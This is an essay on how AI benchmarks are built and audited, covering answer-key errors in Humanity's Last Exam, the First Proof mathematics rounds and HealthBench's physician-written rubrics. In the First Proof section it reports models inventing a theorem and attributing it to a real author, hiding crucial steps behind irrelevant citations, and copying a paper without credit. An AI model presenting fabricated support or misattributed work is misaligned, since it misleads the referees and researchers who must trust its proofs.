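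One question in Humanity's Last Exam is what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published lists of the Earth's noble gases. A model that answered "radon" would have been marked wrong, and the question would have passed the filter. FutureHouse's complaint that the question is trivia is weaker, because the organisers' rules explicitly allowed trivia.

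Another question, of more practical importance, is how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring immediate use for ampoules, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found presentation slides that could mislead a reader into answering one hour, and suggested that the question's writer may have made that mistake.

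The organisers responded by reviewing a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions along the lines FutureHouse had proposed. They found that experts disagreed on about 18% of the subset.

The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. It covered all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the author's explanation. Several frontier models then attempted the question up to eight times, to test whether they could reproduce the official answer. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision using both kinds of evidence, and passed 668 questions without changes.

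Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them. They tried to change as little as possible and to keep what each question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues left the remaining 689 in an "uncertain" set, with notes on why they were in doubt and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

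| Audit | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | Samples of 200 from the whole exam | Disagreement that remained after discussion with the author | 15.4% (final estimate) |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Peer-reviewed evidence that contradicted the answer | About 29% |
| Organisers, in response | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Disagreement after several experts' reviews | About 18% |
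| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 public questions | A fault in the question or answer, or a doubt that reviewers could not settle | 668 passed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

### Why the figures differ

In the Alibaba study, Zhai and colleagues strictly assessed whether each question was usable exactly as published. Their list of defects includes missing assumptions and factual errors, but also badly typeset formulas and answers in the wrong format. A revised question may therefore have already had the right answer, so the result does not show that 73% of the exam has wrong answers.

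The uncertain set partly reflects the limits of the auditors' expertise. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could judge correctness reliably. About 22% of the exam, roughly 550 questions, is in engineering, the humanities, social science and other subjects. A question about medieval law with a small, fixable fault could well have ended up as uncertain because the auditors weren't repairing questions in that field.

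FutureHouse used a narrower test, checking whether the published literature contradicts the answer. This is a good way to find mistakes, and other researchers can look up the same papers. But published papers are sometimes wrong, and a contributor may know this from laboratory work. FutureHouse also looked only at subjects where facts are messy and exceptions are common, so its 29% is not an estimate for the mathematics questions.

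The organisers' 18% depends on how they combined their reviewers' opinions. When they counted a question as disputed if at least one expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's. Counting every objection makes an exam look worse as more people review it. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound answers, and make their mistakes independently, about 14% of sound answers will draw at least one objection, but fewer than 1% will draw objections from a majority.

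The organisers' procedure is biased in the other direction because it included a rebuttal from the question's author. Authors know their questions best but also have a reason to defend them, and an outside expert may defer to a confident specialist on an obscure point. I expect the true share of biology and chemistry questions with wrong answer keys to be near the organisers' range of 18% to 25%, but the evidence does not rule out FutureHouse's figure.

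### The organisers' reply

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* argues that its disagreement rates are in line with those of other well-known benchmarks, and that physicians often disagree about complex cases. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the organisers' own rules required an unambiguous answer that experts in the field would accept. A question on which qualified people still disagree after discussing it does not meet that standard, even if the official answer is correct.

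They also defend using several reviewers. In some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, or a basic concept, that the others had missed and that confirmed the official answer. A lone auditor without that knowledge would have reported an error. This is a good argument against relying on one person's objection in any audit of very specialised material.

Another part of the reply concerns unpublished knowledge. The organisers deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments, to test models on more than what is available online, and outsiders may be unable to verify those answers from the literature. FutureHouse's 29% consists of answers that published evidence contradicts, so this argument covers only cases where the contributor is right and the literature is wrong. It would be a strong reply if FutureHouse had instead counted answers for which it found no support.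 However, if only the contributor can verify an answer, nobody can independently check the key.

Finally, the organisers say that some reviewers misunderstood the multiple-choice questions, which may ask only for the most plausible option. FutureHouse cites a question about which foods people have recorded adult snakeflies eating, for which the official answer is nectar. Several of the other options are native to New Zealand, which has no snakeflies, so nectar is a reasonable guess by elimination. But FutureHouse could not find any record of adult snakeflies eating nectar, and if none exists, the official answer is incorrect even though it is the most plausible option.

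The organisers promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, which would take in corrections and new questions.

### How much the corrections change the scores

Zhai and colleagues ran eight leading models on the original exam and on their corrected version. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, it rose by 30 to 40 points.

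The number of serious errors can be roughly estimated from these two results. If scores on the other questions hardly changed, the faulty ones must have made up between about a sixth (7 divided by 40) and a third (10 divided by 30) of the questions compared. That is well below the 46% of the exam that the team revised, which fits the idea that many revisions were minor.

Some of the gain may come from the method of correction. The auditors used frontier models to look for suspicious answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but a key corrected with models' help is likely to agree with models more often, including when the models share a mistake. Adding a missing assumption can also make a question easier.

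Alibaba also has an interest in the result, since its Qwen models compete on this exam. Nothing in the paper suggests that the team favoured them, and the team released the questions with a record of the changes, so rivals can check them. It would still have been better for a body without its own model to do the work.

Errors in the answer key also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 15% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the easiest way to reproduce an author's mistakes is to have seen the answers.

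### Where the leading models stand

When the exam came out, the models used to filter its questions scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). The organisers acknowledged that these low scores were partly by design. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached 25.3%.

By August 2026 the leading models were scoring above 50% without outside help. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. The 0.6-point gap equals 15 of the 2,500 questions, far fewer than the number with disputed answers, so it is almost no evidence of which model knows more.

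Refusals also complicate the comparison. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%. If those refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 correctly answered about 58% of the questions it attempted. The 55.5% result includes answers from another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, to questions that Fable 5 refused.

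Scores are higher when models can search the web and run code. A web summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without these tools and 64.7% with them. Since the questions and answers are public, a model might find the answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked wrong any answer taken from such a source.

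In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported 70.0% with tools for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest of the 16 results with tools on LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. If all of the organisers' 15.4% were wrong answer keys, they could account for about half of the points Kimi lost. Further gains on the original exam will therefore be hard to interpret.

Testers have begun to move away from the original exam. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original under "Legacy Evaluations". A more accurate answer key makes the scores more trustworthy, but the questions still have short answers that somebody already knows. The organisers cautioned that even a very high score would not show that a model could do research on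 its own.

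## First Proof: mathematicians set and referee their own test

Research mathematicians mostly write proofs. Unlike the short answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader who can follow it. In 2026 a group of mathematicians began testing AI systems on whole proofs, using problems from unpublished research. They named the project First Proof, after the stage in baking when the dough ferments as a single mass.

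### February: ten questions and no marks

Eleven mathematicians ran the first round. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents ten questions that came up in their own research, mostly lemmas (smaller results proved on the way to a larger one). They already had a proof of each, roughly five pages long or less. They posted the proofs in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, after participants had spent about a week with the questions.

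Since the answers had never appeared in public, the organisers could let AI systems search the internet. Google and OpenAI did hold some of the questions early, though not the answers, because the mathematicians had tried about 20 candidate questions on the companies' models before choosing ten. The mathematicians opted out of sharing data for training, but Google kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

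Abouzaid and colleagues said that their list was not yet a benchmark, since ten questions were too few and they had no formal grading scheme. They wanted to learn how such a test might work, and they soon found two problems. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the systems together solved at least six of the ten, but some of the proofs were nearly impossible to vet. Mathematicians discussed the proofs on a message board, but nobody was responsible for judging them.

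It was also unclear how much help the systems had received. OpenAI spent the week running in-house models with feedback from experts. Another team, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, reported two solutions, both still under audit. Their paper, *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, puts "AI-solved" in quotation marks, and its first lesson is that one prompt isn't enough. If a mathematician reads each attempt, picks the promising one and prompts again, the final proof depends partly on that mathematician's judgement. The score of "at least six" therefore reflects the work of both people and models, in unknown proportions.

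### The June procedure

Four mathematicians turned the experiment into a benchmark run by a new non-profit, the First Proof Foundation. Three of them, along with Abouzaid, had been the corresponding authors in February. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

From March to May the organisers collected problems from mathematicians, mostly in the United States. Each problem had to require a non-standard insight and have an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors also registered a statement in advance, saying what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard the problem was. The timing matters because an author who has just seen a model solve a problem may well decide that it was easy all along.

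In late April the contributors tried their problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with no data retained by the providers. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. They dropped another, at its author's request, because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems. But the organisers could not screen the problems against ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because it was not available without data retention. Three of the four systems they later tested relied on that model.

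This screening resembles the filter in Humanity's Last Exam, but it is much less likely to fill the test with wrong official answers. A mathematician in the relevant field checked each human proof beforehand. The graders would also read a system's whole argument, so a correct proof that contradicted the official answer would have a good chance of exposing the mistake.

The organisers ran all the systems themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each entrant submitted a program that used only publicly available models. The organisers started the program on a fresh rented computer, gave it all ten problems and allowed it 24 hours with no further human input. This removed almost all of the doubt about human help. Entrants could still put general mathematical advice into their prompts, but had to write it before they saw the problems.

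OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was given one prompt per problem. The other three entrants were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, split up a problem and check the work. ProofCouncil came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton.

Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of random animals and gave each answer to two or three referees, who chose one of four verdicts:

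- essentially flawless
- minor revisions, for a few errors that someone could readily correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair
- reject, for a strategy that was not clearly salvageable

An answer passed if it received either of the top two verdicts. For errors near the boundary, the referees asked whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without a further check. If so, they classed the revisions as minor. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

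The blinding was incomplete. The editors knew which system had produced each answer, and they turned the referees' recommendations into the final verdicts. One referee on problem 2 had evidently set it, because they complained in their report that an answer cited other papers but not "mine". Neither weakness seems to have changed a result, since the editors' summaries describe no answer on which the referees split between pass and fail. That agreement is reassuring, although the referees worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions.

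On 10 June the organisers published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the editors' reasoning, the harness code, the costs and the logs. Anyone who disputes a verdict can read the proof and the objections to it.

### What passed in June

The organisers received 39 answers instead of 40, because errors on OpenAI's side left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. The editors rated 5 answers essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions, for a total of 17 passes. They sent 3 back for major revisions and rejected 19. ProofCouncil passed six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness five each, and Momus one. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted its Momus run, so the single pass is probably a poor measure of what Momus can do.

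Between them, the four systems passed seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed all seven. A mathematician using all four would still have had to work out which answer to believe.

Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, presented the results as a defeat for AI. The comparison is lopsided because the organisers only accepted problems that a human had already solved, so human mathematicians were bound to score ten out of ten. Nobody asked a mathematician to attempt all ten problems, in ten different fields, within 24 hours.

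The contributors reported that Problem 6, on lattices, had taken its two authors four or five months of serious effort, spread over several years, while Problem 4, in geometry, had taken its author about two weeks at a third of normal working time. Two systems solved Problem 6 essentially flawlessly, but none made substantial progress on Problem 4. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature and were not necessarily harder. Problem 2 fits this explanation because its author had already published a proof of a closely related theorem, which all three systems that passed adapted.

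Problem 3 shows why expert referees were useful. The task was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors had proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that a complete answer might be as hard as a conjecture open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for other values, such as p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and found counterexamples for most values above 1/3. A program comparing this result with the contributors' answer would have marked it wrong. The three referees judged it correct and new, and passed it. However, one of the seven problems counted as solved still has no complete solution from either the contributors or ProofCouncil.

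### What the referees complained about

The proofs often explained routine steps in detail but justified the hardest one by citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. The UCLA harness, for example, justified one line by noting that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. On problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro discussed easy material at length but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important but unrelated works.

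Some of these failures were obvious to anyone who looked up the reference. On problem 4, ChatGPT invented a theorem that matched the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer from it. Others were much harder to catch. On problem 5, ChatGPT cited a real result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows a negligible set of exceptions. The proof depended on the difference. The editors thought that a non-expert would struggle to find the error, and even a good mathematician from another field might have missed it.

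The systems were also bad at giving credit. On problem 2, ProofCouncil followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness cited older work on the subject but not this paper. ChatGPT cited it, but only as background to a different part of the argument. The referees said that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission from a human, but under the grading rules all three answers passed with minor revisions.

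A pass in June therefore means the mathematics was correct or easily corrected. Many passing answers were not fit to publish without revision. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the round was how hard the solutions were to check.

### October: three scores and a penalty for wrong proofs

The third round, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, responded to these complaints. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a badly written proof with poor citations could still get full marks for correctness. The contributors' own proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University to read answers from five systems.

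Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank answer, or one that admitted to being partial, received zero. To see what this does, suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a system believes its proof is right with probability p. Its expected score for handing the proof in is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is above zero only if p is more than one half, so a system does better to submit nothing when its answer is probably wrong. In June, even an answer with a 5% chance of being right was worth submitting, although somebody then had to spend hours finding the mistake.

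An answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5, which still allowed minor errors. The results were:

| System | Entered by | Base models | Web search | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | Several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, one call per problem | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
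| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Team of nine | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

Siege was the only system that declined many problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it declined five, so it was right on three of the five it attempted. But most readers will remember the number of correct answers, which does not reflect the penalty, so a developer that cares about that number should still submit everything. If the organisers want systems to decline problems they can't solve, they should give more prominence to the average score or to the share of submitted proofs that are wrong.

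The table also doesn't reliably show which company has the best model. Siege ran on Claude Opus 5.5 without web search, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was available and was used in ProofCouncil. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but did worse than that model did alone, so a harness can apparently worsen a model's results as well as improve them.

First Proof (2026) firmly concluded that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks. The organisers based this on Humanize, which ran on the open-weight Kimi K3 and made major errors in every answer. The conclusion may be right, but they tested only one open-weight system, in one harness, without the web search that the three best performers had. Running GPT-6 Astra inside Humanize, or Kimi K3 with the prompt that Astra received, would show how much of the gap comes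 from the model.

The referees found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on 4 answers and a negative average on about a third.

### Why the rounds cannot be pooled

It is tempting to add the rounds together, since ten problems give a very imprecise score and thirty would be better. Too much changed between them:

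| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Basis for counting an answer as correct | Informal discussion | Editors' verdict | Average referee score of 0.5 or more |
| Best official score | None | 6 | 9 |

*From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), advises against pooling the June and October results because both the problems and the scoring changed. Nine of the survey's authors disclose that they helped build or lead the UCLA harness. ProofCouncil's combined score would be 15 out of 20, but it would mix results from two different systems, one running mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro in June and the other using GPT-6 Astra by October.

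Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. First Proof's announcement says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each answered two more problems correctly than in June. The OpenAI model went from five to seven, but ProofCouncil went from an official June score of six to nine, an increase of three. Its increase would be two if it got credit for a June answer lost to a technical error. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved that problem.

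Running October's systems on June's problems would not reliably measure progress, because the solutions have been public since June and a newer model may have trained on them. Full publication lets outsiders check the grading, but it also makes the problems unsuitable for testing later models.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this comparison with a newer harness called Ansatz, running it on both sets of problems without web access. A second language model graded the results by comparing conclusions, without reviewing the proofs, and counted nine problems in each set as fully solved. In another of their tests, AI agents that reviewed their own work rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh AI reviewer later rejected 20 of 206 selected from those that had passed. These model-graded scores aren't comparable to the referees' scores.

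### Money and conflicts of interest

The February round had no funding. None of the eleven authors worked or consulted for an AI company during the project, and they promised not to do so while contributing to it.

Paying for 30 referees made this harder. In June the foundation asked companies whose systems it was considering for the test for unrestricted donations. Anthropic and OpenAI gave money, and a grant from Google.org was pending. Charitable funds also contributed, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had contributed by October. The company money helped pay for creating and assessing problems, including modest research funding for each referee, but none of it went to the editors or the foundation's directors. People who contributed problems had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026.

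These rules protect the grading fairly well. The referees benefited from company money but did not know which system had written an answer, so they could hardly favour a donor. The editors did know, but they received none of the money. A referee might recognise a model's style, and Abouzaid and colleagues do not list a ban on referees doing consulting work. But every proof and report is public, so passing a bad proof as a favour would be risky.

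The rules offer less protection before and after grading. The organisers decide who may enter, which version of a system to run and what to put in the headline. They will also need money for the next round, and a company that dislikes its score can stop donating. The contributors' promise also expires, and a mathematician who hopes for a job at an AI company next year has much the same conflict as one who consults for it now.

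The organisers' conduct so far is encouraging. They turned down offers to test the companies' most advanced internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about systems available to them. This ruled out the unreleased version of Claude Mythos and Google's specialised system Aletheia. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see internal models tested. In October the foundation also published a poor result for Siege, which belonged to one of its donors.

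The ban on consulting does not cover ties between academics. Two mathematicians at ETH Zurich contributed problem 3 in June, and ProofCouncil, built largely at ETH Zurich, was the only system to pass it. Nothing suggests a leak, and ProofCouncil missed the central idea of the human solution, which is good evidence that its builders had not seen it. But the field is small enough for such overlaps to recur. For example, Jeremy Avigad, the expert who praised the June design in Castelvecchi's article, heads the institute that hosted the October grading.

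### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Three days earlier, OpenAI had released an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. The medallists call AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics" and argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

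The signatories argued that famous problems have served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method that others could use. They did not deny that AI can solve major problems, but said that if a machine produces the answer without an idea that people can take up, mathematicians lose much of what made the problem worth solving. The declaration also warned that mass-producing true and false statements could destroy the ground in which new ideas grow, according to 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, said in the same article that some companies care only about having solved a problem and neglect understanding it.

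The signatories wrote the text within a week, and one of them, Terence Tao, acknowledged that there had been no time for wide consultation. It still attracted more than 7,000 signatures within days, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). One response came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections would not age well. Nguyen argued that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what counts as understanding or a valid proof. They already accept a classification of finite simple groups whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen's employer has an interest in this argument, but the example is fair evidence that mathematicians can accept a result before any one of them understands all of it. But they have spent decades working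 over that proof, and the signatories worry that nobody will do the same for machine-made proofs that arrive by the hundred.

First Proof's organisers largely share the signatories' view of mathematics. They wrote in February and June that proving a given statement is only the last stage of research, after choosing questions and developing the concepts to answer them. They have no concrete proposal for testing the earlier stages. So the declaration's criticism applies to First Proof's headline scores as much as to companies' published scores, even though mathematicians run the test. Tao, one of the signatories, evidently thought this kind of test worth taking part in, since he was a principal investigator on the UCLA harness entered in June.

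The referees' reports are better evidence of understanding than the scores. One referee described ChatGPT's correct proof for problem 6 as the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", which is very close to what the medallists fear. But on problem 5, ProofCouncil found a new approach, proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human authors had, and impressed its referees. An imperfect proxy can still sometimes pick out real insight. The exposition score added in October is a modest step towards measuring this, since a proof has to be readable to teach its readers anything.

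### What ten problems add after the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was certified by the community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It may now seem pointless to ask whether AI can prove a lemma with a 12-page solution.

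The Riemann proof, like a single successful attack in red-teaming, shows what a model can do at least once, in this case with a mathematician guiding the approach. But a researcher who wants a commercial system to prove a lemma needs to know how often its answer will be right. For GPT-6 Astra in October, the best estimate was seven times in ten, on problems with a known, fairly short proof.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a lecture by Tao to set out what announcements of famous proofs leave unclear. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Outsiders cannot tell how far experts steered the work or how much of the answer was already in the literature, and nobody gives different models the same problems. First Proof deals with nearly all of this by fixing the problems in advance, reporting every failure and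 cost, allowing no human help and comparing several systems. Because its problems are unpublished, a model is also less likely to have seen the answer, though it can still borrow a published proof of something similar.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had posed to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372. That is roughly 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI supplied its prompts for only ten of the results and had already withdrawn three proofs. The release was a remarkable scientific achievement, but it does not give a success rate comparable with First Proof's, because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs itself and the problems were open.

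Scores depend heavily on the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open problems from the collection associated with Paul Erdős, and required machine-checkable proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), compared with 70% of First Proof's October problems. The other four models solved none. First Proof's problems are known to have fairly short proofs, which isn't guaranteed for open problems. Its scores therefore reflect how well models do the routine work of a research paper, and are little evidence of whether they can resolve famous conjectures.

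ProofCouncil scored nine out of ten, so another round of similar problems could show little further progress. Harder problems would leave some room to measure improvement, but their proofs tend to be longer and take referees more time to read. The organisers plan a fourth round for January 2027 and will test open-weight and frontier systems separately.

Computers could do part of the checking. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with complete Lean certificates. But Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. If First Proof asked for machine-checkable proofs, its referees could spend less time looking for errors and more time checking whether the system had proved the right statement, explained it clearly and credited the work it used.

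## Physicians as graders, question writers and red-teamers

Physicians often disagree on whether an answer to a patient is good, more so than referees judging whether a proof is correct. They disagree because an accurate answer can still leave out a warning, cause needless alarm or assume facts the patient never mentioned. Developers, independent researchers and professional bodies have nevertheless recruited clinicians to judge models, and the results depend heavily on how each group designed its evaluation.

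### How HealthBench scores an answer

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which it built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that its 5,000 conversations came partly from synthetic generation and partly from people trying to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a message from a member of the public or a clinician, and the model being tested must write the reply.

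Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. TechRound reports 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. A typical conversation has about 11. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, checks whether the reply meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points and divides the total by the maximum available from the positive criteria. Scores run from 0 to 1, though OpenAI usually reports them as percentages.

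Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever and asks what to do, without giving the baby's age. The model replies that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs emergency care, lists some warning signs, and suggests "small sips of fluid". The criteria and points below are invented:

| Criterion | Points | If "fluid" means milk | If "fluid" includes water |
|---|---|---|---|
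| Says when a young baby with a fever needs emergency care | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Asks how old the baby is | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists warning signs, such as unusual drowsiness | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Recommends water without excluding babies under six months | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total | 20 available | 14 | 6 |
| Score | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Two careful physicians could read "fluid" differently, and that difference could cut a reply's score by more than half. Such disagreements partly cancel out over thousands of conversations, so the average is much steadier than the score for any one reply. But they won't cancel out if the grader always reads vague wording generously.

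If the reply had also recommended aspirin, which is dangerous for a feverish baby, it would still have scored 0.70 because no criterion covered aspirin. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues criticise HealthBench for this gap in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). Their criticism seems right, and it means a high HealthBench score is better evidence of thoroughness than of safety.

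Partial credit can also make a dangerous reply look mediocre. A reply that left out the emergency advice but met the other two positive criteria would get 0.50. PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on 100 tasks with electronic health records, is stricter. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and a program can verify some of these by looking at what the agent did to the record (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

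### Checking the automatic grader

GPT-4.1's verdicts are useful only if physicians would mostly agree with them. OpenAI therefore had physicians judge whether particular replies met particular criteria, and released the results. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed this dataset in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. It contains 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of one conversation, one reply and one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of them.

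The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because they said "met" 77% of the time, much of their agreement could be due to chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with the physicians' using macro F1. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the grader identifies. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met", so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. A grader who always said "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

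(Borgohain and Mariathas also quote agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. As a raw percentage this doesn't fit their own data, in which physicians disagreed on between 19% and 30% of cases in every group. It is probably the F1 range expressed as a percentage.)

So GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. This is a reasonable defence of automatic grading, since OpenAI could hardly pay physicians to mark every reply from every new model, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

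The check covered only 34 general criteria, which HealthBench applies across many conversations. Most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to a single conversation, and the grader may do better or worse on those. Even when the amount of disagreement is equal, the kind can differ, because physicians' idiosyncrasies partly average out when many of them grade, while a single model applies the same biases to every reply. If GPT-4.1 tends to accept phrasing typical of OpenAI's models, all of OpenAI's scores go up. Yes-or-no criteria limit this bias more than an overall quality score would, but don't eliminate it.

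A second grader from another company would help detect it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, paired GPT-5.1 with a small Qwen model that physicians had supervised.

### What the scores show

OpenAI published these results in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
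| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

HealthBench Hard consists of challenging conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 35 points on the full benchmark but by 7 on Consensus, partly because GPT-4o already scored 88.7 on Consensus, which left little room to improve. That score also means GPT-4o did most of what several physicians agreed a reply should do. Much of GPT-5's lead on the full benchmark therefore came from criteria with less evidence that physicians share them.

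OpenAI also had physicians write their own replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working alone did worse than the models of September 2024, but could improve those models' replies by editing them. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. GPT-4.1 was also the grader, so it graded its own replies in that comparison.

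The later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases covering work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to the paper, at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, which is a clear improvement on a rubric that reflects one person's view. The official score also adjusts for length. Otherwise, a model could gain points by mentioning everything that might be relevant, and a busy clinician would have to read it all.

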